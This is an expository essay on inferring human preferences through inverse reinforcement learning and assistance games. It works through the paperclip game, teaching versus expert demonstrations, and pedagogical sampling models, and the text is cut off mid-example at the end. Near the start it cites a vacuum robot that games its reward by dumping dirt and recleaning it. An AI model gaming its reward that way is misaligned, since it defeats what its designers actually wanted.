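# Inferring preferences from a person who is teaching: why the expert assumption fails and why the analysis needs an equilibrium

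## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and the assumption that people act as experts

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The observer, often a robot or a computer program, does not know the person's preferences but tries to satisfy them. Economists and psychologists study a related problem under the name of revealed preferences. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single choices, whereas a robot may have to make sense of a long sequence of actions. Most methods for such sequences assume that the person does the task as well as possible and ignores the observer. But a person who knows that a helpful observer is watching may do better by teaching, and the observer then has to interpret the same actions differently.

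Designers turn to inference because they find it hard to state a goal directly. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome. The program then looks for the behaviour with the highest total. It is easy to write the wrong rule. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retell a textbook case in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car joining a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for the opposite. That rule rewards the car for matching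 speed but not for keeping a safe gap, and the designer has to do more tuning by hand for each such omission.

### Running reinforcement learning backwards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind a given behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, followed with three algorithms for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two motives from that paper, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for an artificial agent that has to succeed in a particular domain.

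An engineer could skip the reward function and have the machine copy the behaviour directly. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into methods that replicate behaviour and methods that recover the hidden objective. The argument for recovering the objective, as Arora and Doshi explain, is that a slight change in the environment is likely to make a copied behaviour useless, while the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to new situations.

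The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it earns. In inverse reinforcement learning everything is given except the reward. Researchers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features,

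$$R(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where for a driver $\phi_1$ might be speed and $\phi_2$ the distance to the next car. The weights together make up the reward parameter $\theta$. The person knows $\theta$; the observer sees only states and actions.

What connects the two is Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each value that the reward parameter might have, sees an action $a$, and moves to

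$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

The prior is the observer's starting point and the action is the evidence. The remaining term, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is the probability that somebody with preferences $\theta$ would do $a$. The observer can't work out this probability from the action alone and needs a model of how preferences produce choices, so the inferred preferences can only be as reliable as that model.

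### The expert assumption, exact and noisy

The simplest model is that people get what they want. In its exact form, the expert assumption is that the observed policy $\pi$ earns at least as much under the person's true $\theta$ as any other policy would: $V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi')$ for every $\pi'$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named this "demonstration by expert". Under this assumption, the person acts as if the observer did not exist. Ng and Russell already make the assumption in their abstract, where they define the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat the demonstrator as an expert who tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features.

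Even when the assumption is true, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. An all-zero reward function, for example, makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the reward functions that fit, preferring the one under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. When the assumption is false, its exact form can lead to badly wrong inferences. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. An observer that assumes every move is perfect might well conclude that the player wanted to lose.

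Most current work therefore uses a softer version. A noisily rational person (also called Boltzmann-rational) chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a';\theta)}}.$$

Here $Q(a;\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ to a person with preferences $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$, the choice is random and reveals nothing about $\theta$. As $\beta$ grows, the formula approaches the exact expert assumption.

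A small case shows the update at work. A person at a counter can take coffee or tea. The observer allows for two possibilities, that coffee is worth 1 to the person and tea 0, or the other way round, and gives each a prior probability of one half. Set $\beta = 1$. A coffee lover then takes coffee with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$, and a tea lover takes it with probability $1/(e+1) \approx 0.27$. The person takes coffee, and by Bayes' rule the probability of a coffee lover rises from 0.5 to

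$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} = 0.73.$$

Under the exact assumption, the same cup would have raised the probability to 1. Now suppose that the person takes coffee on three days and tea on the fourth. Each coffee multiplies the odds that the person prefers coffee by $e$, and the tea divides them by $e$, which leaves odds of $e^2$ to 1, or a probability of about 0.88. Under the exact assumption, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because these choices have probability zero whichever drink the person prefers, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

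The same example shows two limits of the formula. First, the probabilities depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in value between the drinks, so a careful chooser with a mild preference produces the same data as a careless chooser with a strong one. Second, the formula treats errors as accidents that are independent from day to day. If a tea lover takes coffee five mornings running because the pot stands nearer the door, the observer, still assuming $\beta = 1$, puts the probability that this person is a coffee lover above 0.99. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) raises the related objection that a single $\beta$ presumes equal care about every feature of the task, although a demonstrator with limited attention may attend to one feature and neglect another.

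Skalse and Abate studied how much such errors matter. For each standard model of behaviour, they worked out which departures from it still let an observer with unlimited data recover the right preferences. The exact model was highly sensitive to error, while the noisily rational model was robust to at least moderate error. Neither was robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. This is a fair reason to prefer the noisily rational model, though the result concerns what an observer could learn from unlimited data and does not measure how far real people depart from either model.

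An observer cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without assuming a model of how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some such model. A person who always takes coffee may like coffee and choose well, like tea and choose as badly as possible, or take coffee whatever the rewards are. More observation does not separate these explanations, and neither does choosing the simplest, because the perverse ones are about as simple as the sensible one or simpler.

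### Two faults in watching and copying

An observer with an adequate model of the person could simply watch them, infer their reward function, and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this plan and illustrate both with examples about coffee.

A robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a person's behaviour that they want coffee. If it then adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. This is easy to fix by setting the robot's objective from the start as the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and keeping it fixed. What the robot learns about $\theta$ should then only make it better at pursuing that objective.

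The expert assumption is the other fault, and it is harder to repair. Making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot that is watching, because the robot sees only the situations that arise when all goes well. If the jar is full, it never sees where the spare coffee is kept, and if nobody leaves the pot on the hot plate too long, it never sees what to do about that. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it these situations, though this would take longer. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make coffee itself and get it wrong. None of this fits a framework in which the person performs the task as well as possible and the observer passively records it.

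### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

Game theory is the natural tool when each party's best choice depends on what the other does, and four of its terms are enough to begin with. For example, suppose two friends have lost each other in a large railway station and cannot phone. Each can go to the clock or to the bookshop. If both go to the clock, they find each other at once, which is worth 3 to each. If both go to the bookshop, they meet after some searching, which is worth 2 to each. If they go to different places, they get nothing.

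| | Second friend goes to the clock | Second friend goes to the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend goes to the clock** | 3 | 0 |
| **First friend goes to the bookshop** | 0 | 2 |

Each cell needs only one number because both friends receive the same payoff. A game in which all parties always receive the same payoff is called a common-payoff game. The friends have no conflict of interest; their only difficulty is that each must act without knowing what the other will do.

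A strategy specifies what a party will do in every situation it might face, given what it knows in that situation. In the station example, each friend faces only one situation, so a strategy is just a choice of place. In preference inference, the person's strategy specifies an action for every value of $\theta$, and the observer's strategy specifies an action for every behaviour it might see.

A best response is the strategy that gives the highest reward against a given strategy of the other party. If the second friend goes to the bookshop, the first friend's best response is to go there too, even though the clock is the better meeting place. If the first friend thinks that the second will go to the clock with probability $p$, the average reward is $3p$ for going to the clock and $2(1-p)$ for going to the bookshop, so the clock is better whenever $p$ is above 2/5.

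A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither party gains by changing strategy alone. Both friends going to the clock is an equilibrium. So is both going to the bookshop, although each gets a lower payoff there. In a third equilibrium, each friend goes to the clock with probability 2/5, and the average payoff is only 1.2. In a common-payoff game, the pair of strategies with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium, since nobody can improve on it, but an equilibrium need not be the best pair.

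Fixing the first fault in the coffee example makes preference inference a common-payoff game, because the observer now earns exactly what the person earns. Russell calls such a game, in which only the person knows the reward function, an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already published it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the observer's best response to a person who always acts as an expert, but acting as an expert is not necessarily the person's best response to that observer.

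### When the expert assumption is reasonable

The expert assumption requires that the person be good at the task and have no stake in what the observer concludes. The first condition is often doubtful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still learning to act well, and whose early choices are therefore poor evidence of what they want. It proves that an observer can still learn the preferences with guarantees in some versions of the problem, and that no guarantee is possible in others.

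Whether a person has a stake in what the observer does depends on the setting. Arora and Doshi mention a collection of recorded car trajectories on freeways, from which a program can learn how typical drivers weigh safety against speed when they merge. A driver who doesn't know she is being recorded has no reason to merge instructively, so she takes the gap that suits her. A driver who knew about the camera but expected nothing to come of the recording would drive the same way. In both cases, the driver's payoff does not depend on the observer's strategy, so driving well by her own standards is a best response to every strategy the observer could have.

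The assumption is less secure in other uses. Arora and Doshi also list work in which an observer learns the preferences and route of a perimeter patrol to slip past it. Patrollers who suspected this would have good reason to vary their rounds to mislead the observer. In one of the best-known successes of the method, a program learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and a remote-controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from the resulting reward function. An operator who flies so that a machine can learn from the flight has the skill the assumption requires, but also has a stake in what the machine learns.

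## Why a person who is being learned from stops acting as an expert

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) describes a surgeon in the same position as the helicopter operator, because the robot watching her is to become a surgeon itself. She might explain each step, point out mistakes such as cutting too deep or stitching too tightly, and say what she would do if something went wrong, none of which she would do if she were alone.

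The surgeon example makes it plausible that people depart from expert behaviour, but it doesn't show how far they should depart or what they gain by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered both questions for a game small enough to solve by hand.

### The paperclip game

The person and the observer make office supplies for the person. She goes first and has time to make two items, which can be two paperclips (2,0), one paperclip and one staple (1,1), or two staples (0,2). The observer sees what she made and then ends the game by making a much larger batch by itself, which can be (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90). The mixed batch is the largest, with 100 items instead of 90.

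A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta)q.$$

Only the person knows $\theta$, and the observer's prior over it is uniform between 0 and 1. Both parties receive the value of everything the two of them make, so this is an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this type of game an apprenticeship game. It has a learning phase, in which the person and the observer take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the observer acts alone. Here each phase consists of one action.

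An expert chooses as if there were no observer. Two paperclips are worth $2\theta$ to her, one of each item is worth 1, and two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$. She makes two paperclips if $\theta$ is above one half and two staples if it is below. At exactly one half, all three options are worth 1, and in the paper the expert makes one of each.

After seeing her choice, the observer has to choose a batch itself. It will learn nothing more, so its best choice is the batch with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is linear in $\theta$, the expected reward of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $mp + (1-m)q$, where $m$ is the mean of $\theta$ under the observer's current beliefs. In the paperclip game, 90 paperclips have an expected reward of $90m$, 90 staples have $90(1-m)$, and the mixed batch has 50 whatever $m$ is. The mixed batch is best when $m$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. More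 generally, the observer does best in the deployment phase by maximizing the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, each weighted by its probability (Theorem 2 of the paper).

An observer that makes the expert assumption gets the following expected values:

| What the person made | Values of $\theta$ that fit | Mean | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
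| Two paperclips | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 | **67.5** | 50 | 22.5 |
| One of each | exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| Two staples | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 22.5 | 50 | **67.5** |

Its best response is to make a large batch of whatever she made.

In the middle row, the observer sees one of each, which fits only $\theta = 1/2$. That exact value has probability zero, so this observer should never expect to see that choice. The result doesn't depend on this zero-probability case. If the observer instead expects a noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$, that person is as likely to make one of each at $\theta$ as at $1-\theta$, so the mean after that choice is again one half. After two paperclips the mean is about 0.65, which is lower than 3/4 but still well above 5/9. The observer makes the same three batches as before.

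### The person's best response

Now suppose that the person knows how the observer will respond. Each of her options brings a second, larger payoff, and her totals are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two paperclips:}\quad & 2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta,\\
\text{one of each:}\quad & 1 + 50 = 51,\\
\text{two staples:}\quad & 2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 92(1-\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

Making one of each beats making two paperclips when $51 > 92\theta$, or $\theta < 51/92$. It beats making two staples when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, or $\theta > 41/92$. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554), while an expert would do so only at a single value of $\theta$.

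A person with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the observer follows with 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the observer then makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She is 4.08 better off overall.

The trade is worthwhile when $\theta$ is near one half because the person loses almost nothing by choosing a different pair of items, while the observer's choice of batch makes a difference of several units. With a stronger preference, the trade is no longer worthwhile. At $\theta = 0.3$, she wants a large batch of staples, and making two staples gets her that batch. Her total is then 64.4, compared with 51 if she made one of each. For most values of $\theta$, then, her best response is to do what the expert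 does.

She has changed her strategy, so the observer's response may need to change too. If she makes one of each, $\theta$ could now be anywhere from 41/92 to 51/92. Its mean is still one half, so 50 of each is still the best batch. If she makes two paperclips, $\theta$ lies above 51/92 and its mean is about 0.78. Ninety paperclips are worth about 70 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. The case of two staples is symmetric. The observer therefore makes the same batch as before in every case, and the person's strategy is already her best response to that. They have reached a Nash equilibrium, though the game has others.

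### How much teaching gains, and when it gains more

The paper's payoffs also determine how much the person gains on average over all values of $\theta$. (The averages that follow are arithmetic on those payoffs and not figures quoted from the paper.) If the person acts as an expert and the observer responds as in the table, the total is 92 times the larger of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. That larger number averages 3/4, so the pair earns 69. In the equilibrium it earns

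$$2\int_{51/92}^{1} 92\,\theta\,d\theta \;+\; 51\cdot\frac{10}{92} \;\approx\; 63.73 + 5.54 \;=\; 69.27.$$

The average gain is 0.27, or about 0.4 per cent. The person changes her choice only when $\theta$ falls in a range that covers 11 per cent of its possible values. The gain is 5 in the middle of that range and falls to zero at either end.

Teaching adds little because the expert's choice already gives the observer nearly all the information it can use. If the observer could look up $\theta$ directly, it would make the mixed batch whenever $\theta$ lay between 4/9 and 5/9, the person could act as an expert without losing anything, and together they would average 69.28. Teaching achieves about 98 per cent of what perfect knowledge could add.

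A person gains more by teaching when the missing information matters more to the observer's decision. If the mixed batch contained 60 of each instead of 50, an observer that expected an expert would still make 90 paperclips after seeing two, because their expected value, 67.5, is more than the mixed batch's 60. It would therefore still choose wrongly for people with mild preferences. The person would now make one of each for any $\theta$ between 31/92 and 61/92, almost a third of all values, and the average gain would be 2.45, nine times as large as with 50 of each. If all the observer's batches were instead ten times the size, the gain would also be about ten times larger, but it would remain about 0.4 per cent of the total.

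In larger tasks, the observer can have much more to learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a simulated cooking game in which a person and a robot prepare the recipe the person wants. When the robot was trained on the expert assumption, a person who acted as an expert got the right recipe 70 per cent of the time, and a person who taught got it every time.

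Russell retells the paperclip game in *Human Compatible* with a human called Harriet and a robot called Robbie. A paperclip and a staple together are always worth $1. If Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55, she would make two staples when working alone, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each and gives up ten cents. Robbie then makes a mixed batch worth $50.00 instead of 90 staples worth $49.50. Russell says Harriet should make one of each when she values paperclips between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, which agrees with the fractions above.

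The game has more than one equilibrium, although he writes that it has only one. In the others, the person uses the same three choices as a different code. His claim that Robbie acts just as he would if he knew Harriet's preferences exactly is very nearly true, but it fails at 44.5 cents. A Robbie who knew that value would make 50 of each, worth $50.00, rather than 90 staples, worth $49.95. Harriet could get him to do so only by making one of each herself, which would lose her 11 cents on her own items and gain her 5 cents on his. She therefore makes two staples, and he makes 90 more. Such cases make up about one in 400 of the possible values. They arise when sending the more accurate signal would reduce the value of what Harriet makes by more than it would increase the value of what Robbie makes.

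### What the example proves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove a general statement, Theorem 3 of their paper. Write $\pi^{E}$ for the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}(\cdot)$ for the best response to a policy. The theorem is that there are apprenticeship games in which

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^{E})) \neq \pi^{E}.$$

The inner term, $\mathrm{br}(\pi^{E})$, is the observer's best response to an expert, and the outer term is the person's best response to that observer. If the two sides were equal, acting as an expert would be part of an equilibrium. In the paperclip game, they differ for every $\theta$ strictly between 41/92 and 51/92 except 1/2, which proves that there are games where the two sides are not equal.

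It is easy to construct an apprenticeship game in which the expert assumption holds. Suppose the observer can no longer make a mixed batch, only 90 paperclips or 90 staples. It then needs to know only which item the person prefers, and an expert already shows this by making two of that item. If she made one of each, she would have a less valuable pair and would not get a better batch from the observer. The expert's policy is therefore a best response to the observer's, and she has no reason to teach. The freeway driver who expects nothing to come of a recording is a more extreme case in which the assumption holds.

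The games differ in whether the person knows something useful to the observer that her expert choice does not reveal. In the original game, an expert with $\theta = 0.49$ and an expert with $\theta = 0.1$ both make two staples, although a mixed batch would serve the first better. The first person can distinguish herself from the second by making one of each. Most real tasks resemble the original game in this respect, since people's preferences are detailed and a single good performance reveals little of that detail, but this is a judgement that doesn't follow from the theorem.

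A system that interprets people as experts gives those who understand how it works a reason not to act as experts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the system learn fast, even though this earns them less reward. They add that inaccurate assumptions about users are a notorious source of software faults. Their prediction also requires that users know roughly how the system will interpret them and find the effort worthwhile, which the theorem doesn't establish. Only experiments with people can show how often both are true.

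### Teaching as a means and teaching as a goal

The paperclip game does not reward the person for making the observer's beliefs more accurate, or the observer for learning. She teaches because the observer's batch counts towards her payoff and better information leads to a better batch. The observer has a reason to learn because it receives the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a key property of assistance games, because the designer does not have to program teaching or learning as separate objectives.

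An older line of research, called optimal teaching or algorithmic teaching, looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner to the right answer. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) applied this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. In one example, a teacher wants to show an agent that it should reach a target by way of shaded areas on a map, and she can start her demonstration at any of three places. From the first, her route reveals nothing about her preference, and from the second, it reveals only how she ranks roads by length. From the third, she visibly chooses the shaded road, so she should start there.

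Their algorithm picks the starting point whose demonstration would most reduce the learner's uncertainty, adds that demonstration to the set, and repeats. Each step of a demonstration implies that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives, which rules out some of the possible weights on the features of the map. The algorithm measures uncertainty by the share of possible weights that remain, which it estimates from a random sample. The starting points it picks tend to be places where two routes are almost equally good, because only a choice between such routes shows how the teacher weighs one feature against another. To reach a similar performance from random starting points, a learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two of the four test tasks and about eight times as many on the other two.

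The teacher in Cakmak and Lopes chooses where a demonstration starts and then always follows the best route. She gives up no reward within the demonstration, so the expert assumption holds for every step the learner sees. The person in the paperclip game cannot choose a starting point. She can inform the observer only through the items she makes, so teaching conflicts with expert behaviour there.

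A person who aims to inform also chooses differently from one who aims for reward. In the paperclip game, a person who cares only about reducing the observer's uncertainty does best to divide the values of $\theta$ into equal thirds, one for each of her three possible signals. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this strategy to illustrate Theorem 2. After two staples, for instance, the observer's mean for $\theta$ is 1/6, and it makes 90 staples.

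This strategy leaves the observer with less uncertainty than either of the others, but the pair earns less. The average total, calculated as before, is 68.11, which is below the equilibrium's 69.27 and even below the 69 that the pair earns when the person acts as an expert. A person with $\theta = 0.36$, for example, now tells the observer to make a mixed batch worth 50, when she would much rather have 90 staples, worth 57.6. A person who teaches to increase the reward gives the observer only information that will improve its decision, and only when the improvement is worth more than she loses by giving it.

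### Instructive demonstrations in larger problems

In the paperclip game, each player has three choices and only one number is unknown. In a realistic task, the person chooses among a vast number of paths, and her exact best response depends on how each path would change the observer's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can be treated as a planning problem for a single agent. That problem is still hard to solve, so they also propose a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

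The shortcut relies on feature counts, the totals of each feature that a path collects along the way. If $\phi(\tau)$ is the list of feature counts of a path $\tau$, the reward of the path is $\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta$, each count multiplied by its weight and added up. Abbeel and Ng had shown that two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same value. Together with Theorem 2, this implies that an observer that makes the expert assumption will do best with a policy that reproduces the feature counts it saw in the demonstration. A person who knows this can work backwards. She considers which feature counts her true preferences ought to produce, calls them $\phi_{\theta}$, and chooses the demonstration

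$$\tau^{H} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_{\theta} - \phi(\tau)\rVert^{2}.$$

The first term is the reward she collects while demonstrating. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\eta$, for the mismatch between the feature counts she shows and those she wants the observer to see. When $\eta = 0$, the penalty disappears and the rule produces an expert demonstration.

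An invented example shows the effect of the penalty. A map has two pleasant places, and each step spent at the first is worth 1, while each step at the second is worth 0.9. The person has ten steps. An expert spends all ten at the first place and collects 10. Suppose that noisily rational people with these preferences spend an average of 5.5 steps at the first place and 4.5 at the second, and that these averages are $\phi_{\theta}$. The expert's path misses both counts by 4.5, so its score under the rule is $10 - 40.5\eta$. A path with five steps at the first place, one step of travel and four steps at the second collects only 8.6, but it misses each count by just 0.5, so its score is $8.6 - 0.5\eta$. The second path scores higher when $\eta$ exceeds 0.035. Visiting both places helps because the observer compares the person's single path with an average over all the paths it expects from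 somebody with those preferences.

Ideally, the person would minimise the observer's regret, which is the difference between the reward the observer would collect if it knew $\theta$ and the reward it actually collects. Calculating regret for every candidate path takes a lot of computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the mismatch in feature counts as a stand-in. Their rule therefore gives an approximate best response.

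Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot from the middle of the map, one square at a time, while the observer watched. In the second half, the observer controlled the robot. Each feature of the map was strongest at one point and faded with distance, and both parties knew where these points were. The reward parameter gave each feature a random weight between −1 and 1. The observer used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that applies the noisily rational model to whole paths. The researchers ran the simulation with 3 features and with 10. For each number of features, they drew 500 reward parameters and gave the observer one expert and one instructive demonstration per parameter.

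In their example, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the observer learns where the highest reward is but little else. The instructive demonstration visits both areas, so the observer infers a much more accurate map of rewards.

The averages over all reward parameters point the same way. Lower numbers are better on all three measures:

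| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between the paths implied by the inferred and the true rewards | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstration removed nearly all the regret with three features and about three quarters of it with ten. In the ten-feature case, the inferred rewards were hardly more accurate than before, but an observer can be wrong about many weights and still go to the right places. The same pattern appears in the paperclip game, where the person earns more by improving the observer's decisions than by making its beliefs as accurate as possible.

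These numbers are good evidence that expert demonstrations teach this observer badly. They are weaker evidence that teaching is better overall, because all three measure what the observer learned and did, and none includes the reward that the person gave up during the demonstration. The simulated person also knew which algorithm the observer used, an advantage that real people lack. The observer interpreted her as a noisy expert throughout. In the paperclip game, its best response stayed the same after she began to teach, but the simulation did not test whether this also holds on the grid.

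Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how reliably the observer expected the person to choose, which corresponds to $\beta$ in the noisily rational model. The instructive demonstrations led to the lowest regret at an intermediate setting. An observer that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. One that expects near-perfect behaviour is sure that the person will go to the best place and stay there, so it has no good explanation for a visit to the second-best place and may infer the wrong preferences. The person can teach with a detour only if the observer allows for some imperfection, even though she makes the detour deliberately and the observer treats it as a mistake.

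## How teaching changes what a choice reveals

In the grid simulation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the observer could explain a visit to the second-best place only as a mistake. An observer that knew the person was teaching could better explain the visit as her way of showing that the place is worth something. Both observers start from the same prior, see the same path and apply Bayes' rule. They differ only in the choice probabilities $P(a \mid \theta)$, which are a literal person's for the first observer and a teaching person's for the second, so they draw different conclusions from the same act.

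### Choosing examples for a learner

Psychologists worked out a teacher's probabilities for a simpler case, teaching a concept by example. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares what a learner should conclude under three assumptions about how the examples are chosen. Under weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and then says whether it belongs to the concept. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random from the objects that do belong. Under pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the concept picks examples that will help the learner find it.

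In their model, the teacher chooses data $d$ to convey a hypothesis $h$ in proportion to a power of the belief that the data will produce in the learner:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

Dividing by the total over all the data she could choose turns these values into probabilities. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher chooses at random. At $\alpha = 1$ she chooses data in proportion to the learner's resulting belief in $h$, and as $\alpha$ grows she settles on the most convincing data. The learner applies Bayes' rule with $P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)$ as the likelihood. Each calculation depends on the result of the other, and a natural starting point is a learner who assumes the examples are random.

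*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the model with the concept "even numbers". A teacher gives three examples from a finite list and may repeat them. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable if she draws at random, but a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

An invented example shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on how it assumes the examples were chosen. Suppose the concept is either "the even numbers up to 202" (there are 101) or "the number 2", and the learner gives each a prior probability of one half. The learner sees 2, 2, 2. Under weak sampling, these examples are equally likely under both concepts, so the probability of "even numbers" stays at one half. Under strong sampling, random draws from the even numbers would produce this sequence once in $101^3$ attempts, so the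 probability falls to about one in a million. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ who expects the learner to reason this way will choose 2, 18, 202 about a million times as often as 2, 2, 2 to teach "even numbers". A learner who knows this puts the probability of "even numbers" at about one in a trillion after seeing 2, 2, 2.

Which examples are good depends on the alternatives the learner has in mind. If "even numbers below ten" is also a possibility, 2, 4, 6 becomes a poor choice for teaching "even numbers up to 202", because a learner who assumes strong sampling would favour the smaller concept by about 16,000 to 1.

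### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues carried the model over from examples to sequences of actions. The teacher's data are now a path $\tau$ through a Markov decision process, and the hypothesis is the reward parameter. In the notation used so far, their three formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{doing}}(\tau \mid \theta) &= \prod_t \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_t,a_t;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s_t,a';\theta)}},\\[4pt]
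P_{\text{observing}}(\theta \mid \tau) &= \frac{P_{\text{doing}}(\tau \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P_{\text{doing}}(\tau \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')},\\[4pt]
P_{\text{showing}}(\tau \mid \theta) &= \frac{P_{\text{observing}}(\theta \mid \tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{observing}}(\theta \mid \tau')^{\alpha}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Doing is the behaviour of a literal person who is noisily rational at every step. Observing is the belief of a literal observer who has seen the whole path. Showing is the behaviour of a teaching person who anticipates that belief. A pragmatic observer uses $P_{\text{showing}}$ in Bayes' rule instead of the literal observer's $P_{\text{doing}}$.

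The sum in the showing formula runs over every path the person could take, and there are usually far too many to list. Ho and colleagues therefore keep a path only if it is below a maximum length and a literal person would take it with more than a tiny probability under at least one of the possible reward functions. They calculate the doing probability of each remaining path under each reward function and then apply the other two formulas to the resulting table.

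In one task, a grid has three possible goals, and a person heading for one of them can go right then up, or up then right. The two routes are equally long, so someone who only wants to reach the goal has no reason to prefer either. But a person heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also go right at first. The showing model therefore gives a higher probability to going up first, because that route reveals sooner which of the two goals the person is heading for.

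The showing formula contains no term for the reward the person collects along the way. Suppose one path is a tenth as likely as another under every reward function, perhaps because it includes a pointless detour. The factor of ten cancels when the observer applies Bayes' rule, so both paths lead to the same belief, and the showing model chooses them equally often. When extra steps carry almost no penalty, the model predicts loops, in which the person goes back to repeat an informative step. Some people did walk in loops when Ho and colleagues asked them to show a task.

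### What a teacher leaves undone

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example small enough to solve completely. A robot watches a person walk to her destination and wants to learn whether walking on the grass is fine. It already knows the pavement is. She can reach her destination equally well by either surface. A literal person is equally likely to take either if grass is fine, and takes the pavement if grass is off limits.

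Give the two possibilities equal prior probabilities and suppose that she takes the pavement. The literal observer's belief that grass is fine becomes

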